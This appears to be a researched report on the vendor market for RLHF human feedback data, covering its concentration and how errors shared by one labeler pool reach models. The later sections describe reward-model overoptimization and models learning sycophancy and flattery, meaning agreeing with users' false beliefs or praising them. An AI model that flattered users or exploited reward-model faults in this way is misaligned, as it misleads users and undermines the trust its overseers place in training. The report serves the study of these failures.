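# Concentration in the supply of human feedback data and its effects on alignment training

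## What human feedback data is and how labs buy it

Human feedback data consists of judgments, example answers and grading criteria that people write and AI labs use to train or evaluate their models. Paid workers, called labelers, might compare two chatbot answers, write a good reply to a legal question, or list the points that a sound medical answer has to cover. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta buy much of this data from vendors, which are outside companies that recruit labelers, manage their work and sell the results. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the best-known vendors.

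The labs rely on a fairly small number of vendors, often the same ones. This matters for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers and users intend, because the labelers' judgments determine what models are trained to do. If a few companies pick the labelers and check the work for several labs, those companies' habits and mistakes could end up in several models.

The best-known use of the data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. First, the lab trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, it collects people's preferences between answers and trains another model, the reward model, to predict them. Third, it adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

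### One comparison, from prompt to model

Suppose a lab wants its chatbot to handle everyday medical questions better. It writes a prompt in which a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The lab's current model generates two answers. Answer A explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, alongside some blood pressure drugs, strain the kidneys, and it suggests a word with a pharmacist. Answer B says cheerfully that ibuprofen is fine. (In other projects the labelers write the prompts themselves, or hold a whole conversation with the model and choose between two replies as they go.)

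The lab also writes detailed guidelines, for example on putting accuracy above friendliness and on what to do when both answers are poor. Unclear instructions lower the quality of the feedback and can also bias it systematically, as Lodoen and Orchard (2025) note in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The vendor assigns the task to a labeler, who reads both answers and marks a preference, usually on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an eight-point scale has no tie. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, but Lambert points out that it reduced each mark to a choice of A or B before training the reward model. The resulting label is therefore the same whether the labeler slightly preferred A or thought B could seriously injure someone. Choosing A also doesn't mean that A is correct,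 since both answers may be wrong.

Our labeler picks A. The choice now becomes training data for the reward model, which is typically a language model with a modified final layer, so that it outputs a single number, the score r, for any answer. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

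If the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. This means the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap between the scores.

Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's actual choice. For a choice of A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the labeler had picked B, the penalty would have been −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and training would have adjusted the scores almost three times as strongly, in the other direction. Over many labels, these adjustments balance out. If 73 labelers in 100 choose A, the total penalty is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. The formula doesn't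 take into account whether the advice about ibuprofen is right, so if 73 in 100 choose the cheerful answer B instead, the penalty is lowest when B leads by about 1.

In the last step, the language model generates new answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Labs usually add a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from where it started. No labeler needs to read the new answers. Labelers influence the finished model through what the reward model learned from their earlier choices.

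### Other kinds of data on sale

Vendors sell comparisons, the classic product, and several other kinds of data. For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who do this work at different stages of production. Some write example answers, called golden outputs, for the model to imitate. Some write out each step they took to reach such an answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Others look for requests that make the model fail, because labs sometimes want data only for tasks their models cannot yet do.

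Rubrics have become a large part of the business. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to a particular task, often with weights. For the ibuprofen question, it might give 5 points for asking which blood pressure drug the user takes, 3 for mentioning the kidneys, and −2 for telling the user to stop the tablets. Another model checks an answer against the list, and the total serves as the reward. Language models can draft rubrics too, but for professional work labs pay people to write them. Dzieza and Field (2025), in *Feeding the machine*, report that spending ten hours or more on a single rubric is not unusual, and that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run, according to people in the industry. At $100 an hour, a ten-hour rubric costs $1,000 in labor, whereas Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10.

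Safety judgments are a separate category. Labelers either try to provoke a model into harmful output, which is called red-teaming, or judge whether it rightly refused a dangerous request and took enough care with a sensitive one.

Vendors also build simulated task environments, which are simplified copies of software or whole workplaces where a model practices by trial and error and is scored against a rubric. Some imitate a single product, such as a food delivery site. To simulate a workplace, Mercor has teams of consultants, bankers or lawyers role-play a company for days, producing a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts. Dzieza came across one such project called Management Consulting World No. 133, a name that gives some idea of how many there are.

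### Who stands between the lab and the labeler

A lab rarely deals with the people whose judgments it buys, and there may be more than one company in between. In early 2024, Scale AI needed 1,200 software engineers to produce coding data for its customers, and it turned to Mercor, then an automated staffing agency, to find them. The engineers' work would pass through Scale before reaching a lab. Dzieza and Field write that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, soon decided to sell to the labs directly. A recruiter can add another company to the chain. One labeler in Dzieza's account answered a LinkedIn advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles, which sent her to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. She never learned who the final buyer of the work was.

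Labelers usually do not know who the client is. Projects have code names, and managers refer to the customer only as "the client". Labelers who work out the client's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project, and they may describe their work only in very general terms. This protects the labs' secrets, but it also makes the data worse, because labelers who do not know what a task is for are less able to notice when a guideline produces the wrong result.

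The lab sees its own guidelines, the finished data and the effect on its model. It does not hire the labelers, so most of what it knows about them comes from the vendor. Lambert considers it an open question who completes the data and whether professional labelers follow the instructions or their own values.

The vendor knows the most. It has the lab's guidelines and knows who the labelers are. Mercor also uses monitoring software to track their working time to the second. A vendor with several customers can hold several labs' guidelines. A subcontractor that only finds the workers knows much less. Outsiders know almost nothing. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

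### How a contract runs

Public descriptions of the buying process are scarce, and Lambert's is the most detailed. It reflects a buyer's experience with fairly small contracts, so the largest labs may well get different treatment.

A lab's first difficulty is getting a vendor's attention, because vendors can organize only so many qualified people at a time and give priority to customers with large budgets, an influential name or the promise of big future orders. Lambert compares this to buying scarce Nvidia chips, where connections matter a lot. Well-known teams may get a discount on their first batches, while unknown ones may have to wait. Lambert also reports that, after a contract was signed, vendors repeatedly delivered what they had promised only when the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that some vendors advertised customers they had never worked for. Default contract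 terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

Next, the two sides agree on guidelines and a schedule. In high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding, the buyer must book labelers weeks ahead and cannot easily postpone if its model is late.

A typical preference contract runs for about six weeks, with a delivery every week. The early weeks are for calibration. The lab inspects each batch, and if labelers misread an instruction or the instruction was a bad one, it revises the guidelines before the next batch. It expects to discard more of the early data than of the later data. If all goes well, the data visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Meta collected preference data in 14 batches for Llama 2, a model it released openly in 2023.

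Labs need preference data quickly because it works best when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Different models produce different kinds of answers and make different kinds of mistakes, so the lab has to supply a recent version of its model for labelers to judge, and comparisons made on an old version become less useful. Labs therefore cannot simply stockpile preferences for later use, though example answers do not become outdated in the same way.

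In Lambert's illustration, a smaller contract costs about $500,000. At $1 to $10 per comparison, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons before any are discarded. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data are probably never used in a final model. Few organizations can afford to lose that much, which is one reason many smaller teams use AI-generated feedback instead.

### From crowdworkers to paid professionals

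The people who label training data have changed. In the early 2010s, researchers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pay thousands of people pennies to label pictures of cats and dogs. Scale AI built a more managed version for self-driving cars. Chatbots required harder judgments. Almost anyone can identify a cat, but a layperson might well prefer a cheerful answer about ibuprofen to a more accurate one. For this work, Surge AI recruited more selectively and paid around $30 an hour.

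Preference data then proved to have limits too, by Dzieza and Field's account. Models trained on it learned superficial tricks, such as telling users they had made an excellent point, and even expert comparisons often yielded answers that only sounded more expert. Coding was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether a program runs. No such test exists for a legal brief or a consulting report, so the labs began paying lawyers and consultants to spell out what a good one looks like. The labs kept buying the older kinds of data, but the balance has shifted toward experts, who now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

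The same article, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, gives advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects such advertisements from the vendors' public job boards. On December 4, 2026 the median hourly rates of the highest- and lowest-paying vendors looked like this:

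| Field | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Red-teaming and safety, roles open to US residents | $150 (AfterQuery) | $50 (Mercor) |

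Vendors hire in different countries, which explains some of the spread in the first four rows. Even among jobs open to US residents, though, the highest-paying vendor typically advertises more than four times the rate of the lowest-paying one for the same broad kind of work.

Advertised rates are also a poor guide to what contractors earn. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), or roughly $135 each. At $100 an hour, that is less than an hour and a half of work. So either most contractors get few hours or most earn far less than the advertised rates, and Dzieza's interviews suggest some of both. Labelers described waiting weeks for tasks that then ran out quickly, and about 5,000 people on a Mercor project tagging Instagram videos for Meta earned $21 an hour.

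## How concentrated the supply is

A few vendors appear to supply most of the expert data that the leading AI labs buy, but they make up a fairly small part of the data-labeling industry. The evidence is patchy because Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI are private companies that do not have to publish accounts. Estimates of their market shares depend on leaked documents, remarks to journalists and a good deal of guesswork by analysts.

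### The main vendors

The best figures are for Mercor and come from leaked financial documents, which Cory Weinberg and Julia Hornstein reported on in July 2026 in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which puts 2025 at about $361 million. Gross revenue includes the roughly two thirds that Mercor passes on to its contractors.

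Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gave a much higher figure, saying that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Annualized revenue here is one month's revenue, about $167 million, multiplied by twelve. If both figures are right, revenue averaged only about $89 million a month from January to May, so June was either an exceptional month or followed months of very rapid growth.

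Mercor told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) claims that Mercor has a network of more than five million experts. Only about 30,000 of them work in a given week, according to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

Scale AI, of which Meta owns 49%, told Forbes that its revenue was $870 million in 2024 and just under $1 billion in 2025 (*Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). These totals overstate its sales of human feedback data, because the company also builds AI applications for businesses and governments. In its review of the year, Scale AI (2026) reported strong growth in both lines of business but did not give the revenue from each. Scale also won a $500 million Pentagon contract that is unrelated to labs' training data (Bloomberg,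 *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026).

Surge AI's revenue is known only from estimates. *Surge AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts annualized revenue at $1.2 billion in 2024, with most of the growth coming from about 12 labs, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025 without giving a source. Sacra's estimate may be unreliable, because its *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* put Scale's annualized revenue at $1.5 billion at the end of 2024, over 70% above the revenue Scale later reported for that year. A growing company's annualized revenue in December should be higher than its revenue for the year, but probably not by that much.

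Estimates of Surge's workforce differ even more. Sacra counts about 50,000 contractors and 130 employees, but in 2025 Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, cited more than one million contractors, according to AI Engineer. The lower number may cover only active labelers and the higher one everyone who ever signed up. Either way, the vendors' headcounts can't be used to compare their size.

Soon after Meta bought its stake in Scale in June 2025, The Information called Surge the largest data-labeling firm. Mercor may have overtaken it since. Mercor's annualized revenue for June 2026 exceeds Surge's reported revenue for 2025, but there is no comparable 2026 figure for Surge.

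Turing, Handshake, micro1 and Invisible appear to be smaller. Turing began by matching companies with remote software engineers, and Invisible began by taking on outsourced office work. Micro1 uses AI to vet the experts it recruits. Handshake, a job network for students and graduates, draws on its academic connections. According to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026), Handshake also employs about 800 experts full time, which is unusual in a business that relies on contractors. Much less information is available about the revenue of these four companies, so the calculation below assumes $250 million a year for each and then tries other values.

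### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of all sellers' squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², with each share s in percent

One seller with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, and ten equal sellers give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. For example, one firm with 40% of the market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400.

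In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount.

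Calculating market shares requires deciding which sellers belong in the market. The US antitrust agencies ask whether a company that controlled the entire supply of a product could profitably raise its price by a small but significant amount, often 5%. If too many customers would switch to a substitute, the substitute belongs in the market too. If cardiologists became 5% more expensive, a lab that needs them to write rubrics would not switch to people who outline pedestrians in photographs, which suggests a narrow market for expert data. But the lab might recruit cardiologists itself, using software from companies such as Labelbox, or replace some of their judgments with AI-generated feedback. If many labs would do that, a narrow definition exaggerates the vendors' power.

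*If I Did It*, an essay on the structure of Meta's deal, gives the only published figure for Scale's market share. Its range of 5–15% is based on unnamed estimates and depends on how the market is defined. The essay adds that the share is probably much higher among the top six or seven labs. If Scale's revenue of about $1 billion in 2025 was 10% of the market, the middle of that range, the whole data-labeling market was worth about $10 billion. The table uses this total for the broad definition of the market. For the narrow definition, expert data for leading labs, it counts only the seven vendors.

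| Vendor | 2025 revenue | Share of all data labeling | Points | Share of expert data for labs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 14% | 196 | 37.2% | 1,386 |
| Scale AI | $1 billion | 10% | 100 | 26.6% | 707 |
| Mercor | $361 million | 3.6% | 13 | 9.6% | 92 |
| Turing, Handshake, micro1 and Invisible | $250 million each (assumed) | 2.5% each | 25 | 6.6% each | 177 |
| All others | $6.2 billion | 62.4% | 0–156 | not counted | – |
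| **HHI** | | | **about 330–490** | | **about 2,360** |

(The range for "all others" runs from a multitude of tiny firms to firms with 2.5% each.)

The same companies with the same revenues therefore give an index far below the threshold or well above it, depending on how broadly the market is defined. If Surge bought Scale, the index for all data labeling would rise by 280 points and still be under 800. In the narrow market, the index would rise by nearly 2,000 points, and the agencies would presume that the purchase harmed competition.

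The result for the broad market is fairly secure, because the index stays below about 920 for any Scale share between 5% and 15%. The narrow result depends more on the assumptions. If only half of Scale's revenue came from data for labs, the index would barely change, to about 2,440. But if the four smaller vendors earned just $100 million each, it would be about 3,130, and if they earned $500 million each, it would fall to almost exactly 1,800. Counting other expert vendors, such as AfterQuery, would lower the index further. So the market for expert data was probably highly concentrated in 2025, but better figures could overturn that conclusion.

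Mercor's growth in 2026 has changed the ranking of suppliers more than the concentration index. Doubling its first-half revenue and excluding customers that don't build foundation models gives about $1.1 billion a year. If we count Surge's 2025 revenue, half of Scale's and $250 million for each of the others, Mercor's share would rise from about 10% to 28%, but the index would still be around 2,300. This overstates Mercor's share if Surge has grown too, as it presumably has.

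### Few buyers too

The vendors and the labs depend on each other. According to the leaked documents, about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that labs such as OpenAI build. Some later accounts of the leak are inaccurate. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), for example, describes the 70% increase as growth over the same period a year earlier, but The Information compared the first half of 2026 with the whole of 2025.

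The Information pointed out that one of Mercor's big customers could switch to a rival. Surge faces the same risk, with about 12 customers accounting for more than $1 billion in revenue, or roughly $100 million each. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, but Mercor's revenue kept growing.

A handful of large customers should also be able to force prices down, but there is little sign of this in Mercor's accounts. According to 茄子, its gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% next year. This is weak evidence, because a vendor can also improve its margin by paying labelers less or selling different products. Still, a supplier whose customers could dictate its prices would not normally expect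 its margin to grow that quickly.

Mercor plans to depend less on the labs. It forecasts that they will provide under a third of its revenue by 2030, with the rest coming from AI startups and large companies in other industries. This forecast comes from fundraising material, so it deserves some skepticism. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures told Riley that Mercor had built "something hard to replicate", but his praise also deserves some skepticism because Sapphire had just invested in the company.

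For alignment, the overlap between vendors' customers may matter more than the HHI. The index was designed to gauge whether sellers can raise prices, and it doesn't measure how many labs each vendor supplies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear on both Surge's and Mercor's customer lists. A vendor with 10% of the market that supplies all three could influence more labs' models than a vendor with 30% that supplies only one.

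### Why labs use so few vendors

Recruiting favors large vendors. Sacra describes a network effect in which experts sign up with vendors that have plenty of work, and labs buy from vendors that have plenty of experts. A vendor with a long list of people who have passed its tests can also start a project sooner than one that must advertise first, which matters when a lab needs 200 cardiologists next week.

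Labs also have to trust their vendors with unreleased model outputs, safety data and rubrics, which a competitor could use to infer a lab's plans. Each additional vendor requires another security review and might leak, so labs have a good reason to use few vendors. In a small market, even a large vendor can lose that trust quickly, as Scale did after Meta bought a stake in it.

Contracts can also be too large for a newcomer. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Sacra. A vendor needs project managers and quality checkers to handle an order of that size. It also needs cash to pay contractors on time if the labs pay their bills later. If Mercor pays two thirds of its revenue to contractors, it paid them about $110 million in June 2026.

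### Why the leaders are not secure

Despite these advantages, the leading vendors have found it hard to keep their positions. Mercor had annual gross revenue of only $10 million two years before the leak, according to The Information. Surge passed $1 billion in annual revenue before it sought any outside investment. Neither company needed a factory or chip plant to compete. Recruiting labelers takes money and skill, but a vendor can expand by hiring contractors for one project at a time.

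Labs can also switch vendors fairly easily. Preference contracts often last only about six weeks, Surge charges by the task, and comparisons from different vendors have much the same format. A lab that switches keeps its guidelines, though it has to repeat calibration with new labelers. Sacra argues that switching is harder for specialized work in mathematics, law and coding, because labs build the experts' work into their training process. That is plausible, but Google and OpenAI both pulled back from Scale soon after the Meta deal.

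Multi-sourcing, or buying the same kind of data from several vendors at once, makes switching even easier. A lab that already uses Surge and Mercor can compare their work and move its next order without a new security review. Multi-sourcing also keeps both vendors in business, but it does less to diversify the judgments in the data if the same labelers work for both companies.

A vendor that raised its prices sharply or delivered poor data would probably lose orders within months, so a high concentration index need not mean high prices. But the labs tend to move their orders to another large vendor, so a few companies still do much of the work.

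### Acquisitions and new Chinese vendors

Established vendors are also buying younger companies. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice on. Foody attributes the purchase to the need for realistic practice environments. He had personally invested in Deeptune before Mercor bought it, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

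Mercor's purchase of Deeptune hardly affects the HHI for comparisons or rubrics, because Deeptune specialized in software environments. But a lab can now get the simulated office, the tasks and the experts' grading criteria from Mercor alone. That saves the lab from having to fit three suppliers' work together, but it also lets one vendor shape both the tasks a model practices and the standard for success.

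Scale has meanwhile been focusing on customers other than the labs. In July 2026 it chose a former Google Cloud executive as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, sees this as a further sign of its turn toward business software. If Scale does less work for the labs, the market for the data they buy could become more concentrated without any merger.

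New competitors are appearing in China. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes UniPat, a company less than a year old that was reportedly negotiating in September 2026 to raise $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. Alibaba was said to be leading the investment, with Tencent taking part, so two companies that train their own models might come to own part of a vendor. Other newcomers include Humanlaya and Copula Lab. They sell tasks, environments and automatic checks more than simple labels, and a single record of someone completing a complicated piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500).

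The vendors' valuations assume a lot of growth. Z Finance estimates that China spends between one and two billion yuan a year on high-end training data, at most about $300 million, so UniPat alone would be worth more than eight times what all its potential domestic customers spend in a year. Customers are also becoming stricter. They test each vendor's data by training a model with and without it, and permanently drop vendors whose data does not help.

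The number of Chinese vendors may overstate how much choice labs have. Z Finance describes orders that pass through several layers of subcontractors, until an order worth 5 million yuan pays only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item at the lowest layer. A lab that buys from two vendors could therefore get data from the same subcontractor.

The Chinese newcomers will also have to compete with US vendors. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The six largest Chinese labs already spend about $500 million a year with US vendors, according to Forbes reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

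## How errors shared by one labeler pool reach the model

Labs buy thousands of comparisons partly because individual labelers are unreliable. One may misread a question, and another may pick the wrong end of the scale. Such mistakes mostly cancel out in a large dataset if they are independent, but not if the labelers all err in the same direction. Labelers at one vendor may well do so, since they passed the same entry test, trained on the same examples and follow the same guidelines.

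### Why buying more labels may not help

Suppose a lab wants to estimate how often people prefer a cheerful answer to an equally accurate blunt one, and the true figure is 50%. With 100 independent labels, the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000, it will typically be off by about half a point, because the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

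Now let the errors of any two labels have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If a single label's error has variance σ², the average of n labels has this variance:

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent labels, the second factor is 1. For correlated ones it is larger, so the dataset is only as precise as a smaller set of independent labels. The size of that smaller set is the effective sample size:

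effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.01 is far too weak to notice when comparing two labelers. But it reduces 10,000 labels to the information in about 99 independent ones (10,000 / 100.99), so the lab's estimate is again typically 5 points off. Another 10,000 labels from the same pool would raise the effective sample size by about half a label, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

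If the lab instead buys 2,500 labels from each of four unrelated vendors, each batch is worth about 96 independent labels and the whole order about 385. The typical error falls to 2.5 points for the same number of labels. The gain depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation within a vendor | Effective size, 10,000 labels from one vendor | Effective size, 2,500 from each of four unrelated vendors |
|---|---|---|
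| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 909 | 2,858 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 385 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 |

It is unclear which row is realistic because nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF labelers (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). The paper's illustration assumes a correlation of 0.1, at which 1,000 labelers in groups of 200 are statistically equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

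Using several vendors helps only with errors that differ between vendors. Suppose the lab's own guidelines make every labeler at every vendor a little too fond of cheerfulness, by an amount b. The expected squared error of the lab's estimate is then

b² + σ² / effective sample size

and buying labels shrinks only the second term. If b is 3 points, ten million labels would put the figure very precisely at 53%. The bias need not affect everyone, either. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 points, the average still moves by 3.

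The usual checks can easily miss errors that labelers share. Labelers with the same bias agree with each other, so a high rate of agreement looks like good quality. Testing the reward model on labels held back from training doesn't help if the same people provided them.

### Do models pick up the habits of the people who write the data?

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this with BERT, a 2018 language model, on three datasets whose examples came from fairly small groups of crowdworkers. First they added each writer's ID to the examples, which should make no difference if the model relies only on the question. Then they trained the model without the examples from five writers and tested it on those examples, repeating this for five different groups of writers. The last column shows how accuracy compared with a random split of the same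 size.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without and with the writer's ID | Change on unseen writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2%, 56.4% | −23 to −12 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6%, 55.3% | −10 to +7 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9%, 84.5% | −5 to +3 |

The ID helped in all three, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance. The model could often identify the most productive writers from their text alone, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 for the top five in CommonsenseQA.

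Geva and colleagues tested whether unseen writers had simply written harder questions. They took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of the writer's examples into the training data, keeping its size constant. In the two smaller datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the problem had been the model's lack of exposure to the writer rather than the difficulty of the questions. Accuracy barely changed in MNLI, perhaps because it has far more examples and no small group of writers dominates it.

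BERT is tiny by current standards, and these workers wrote exam questions rather than comparing chatbot answers. The closest equivalents today are example answers and rubrics, which a few dozen specialists may write for an entire project. The study also implies that if the same people write the training data and the test, a model can score well partly because it has learned their habits. A lab that buys both from one vendor may therefore overestimate its model's ability.

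### From a small bias to a large one

Training on preferences can also make a bias bigger. Take the labelers who are 3 points too fond of cheerfulness. When two answers deserve equal scores, 53% choose the cheerful one, and under the Bradley-Terry model the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the cheerful answer by

exp(0.12 / λ)

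where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a λ of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. If the original model gave each answer half the time, the trained one gives the cheerful answer about 77% of the time. The calculation assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum, which it doesn't in practice, and the λ is only an example. It does show how a preference that is barely visible among labelers can become a habit in the model. (Training amplifies the preferences that the lab wants in the same way.)

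A very small part of the data can also bias a reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that adding 0.7% of comparisons (700 in an order of 100,000) that favored an answer with a list over one without raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. A real vendor's habits are unlikely to be so consistent, but the result suggests that even a supplier with a small share of an order could bias the model.

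Some faults of a reward model don't come from its labelers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of answers correlated positively with the choices of trained preference models (+0.36 on average) but slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12).

What happens when training pushes too hard on a faulty reward model? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the classic experiment. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the labelers and decided every comparison. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized a language model against them. The small models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. When the language model simply generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gain in gold score followed this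 curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. But the gold model was right by definition, so the experiment measured only how far the reward model departs from its labelers. Real labelers can also depart from what the lab wants, and more data from the same pool brings the reward model closer to their judgments, including the errors they share.

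Even with accurate labels, returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons and a much larger gold model. They found that, as long as data is the limiting factor, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases the gain by about 12%. They proved that the rule also holds for noisy labels, but only if the labels' errors are independent, so it can't be used to calculate how much harm a shared bias does.

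Labs can reduce over-optimization by training several reward models and combining their scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found such combinations much more robust than single reward models, except where all the members had similar error patterns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that combining models removes independent errors but not shared ones. Reward models trained on the same biased labels would presumably share the bias, even if they differed in every other way.

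### Sycophancy, from labelers to model

The most complete account of how a shared bias travels through training concerns sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that light training changes the probability of agreeing by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

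where p is the probability that the original model agrees and β is the strength of the training, the inverse of λ above. (It is unrelated to Gao and colleagues' β.) A model that agrees half the time has a p(1 − p) of 0.25, while one that agrees 2% of the time has about 0.02. The same reward gap therefore moves the undecided model more than twelve times as far. Under heavier training the averages become a poor guide, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can decide the outcome.

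The gap in average scores between agreeing and correcting answers depends on the average log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one, not on the majority vote. Near-unanimous rejection of a few terrible answers can therefore outweigh a general preference for agreeable ones. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer each of nine agreeing answers to a correction, but only 1% prefer a tenth, which endorses a dangerous dose. The agreeing answers win nine of the ten comparisons and 54% of all votes, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

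The theory assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so the sycophancy it predicts does not come from a shortage of data. To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As the theory predicts, choosing the best-scoring answer from more candidates made sycophancy more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the rest.

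The experiment started from finished reward models, so it can't show how much of the tilt came from labelers. Shapira and colleagues do cite an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer answers matching the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the same labeler writes the prompt and judges the answers, because a labeler with a misconception may reward answers that agree with it. Nobody seems to have tested this yet, but a vendor could by giving the two jobs to different people.

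Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. This remedy needs software that reliably detects agreement, and they have not tested it in training.

### A hypothesis about working conditions

Labelers might also share a bias because they work under the same stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who judge answers under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and delay practical advice. If so, the reward model could learn that preference, and the trained model might give distressed users too much comfort.

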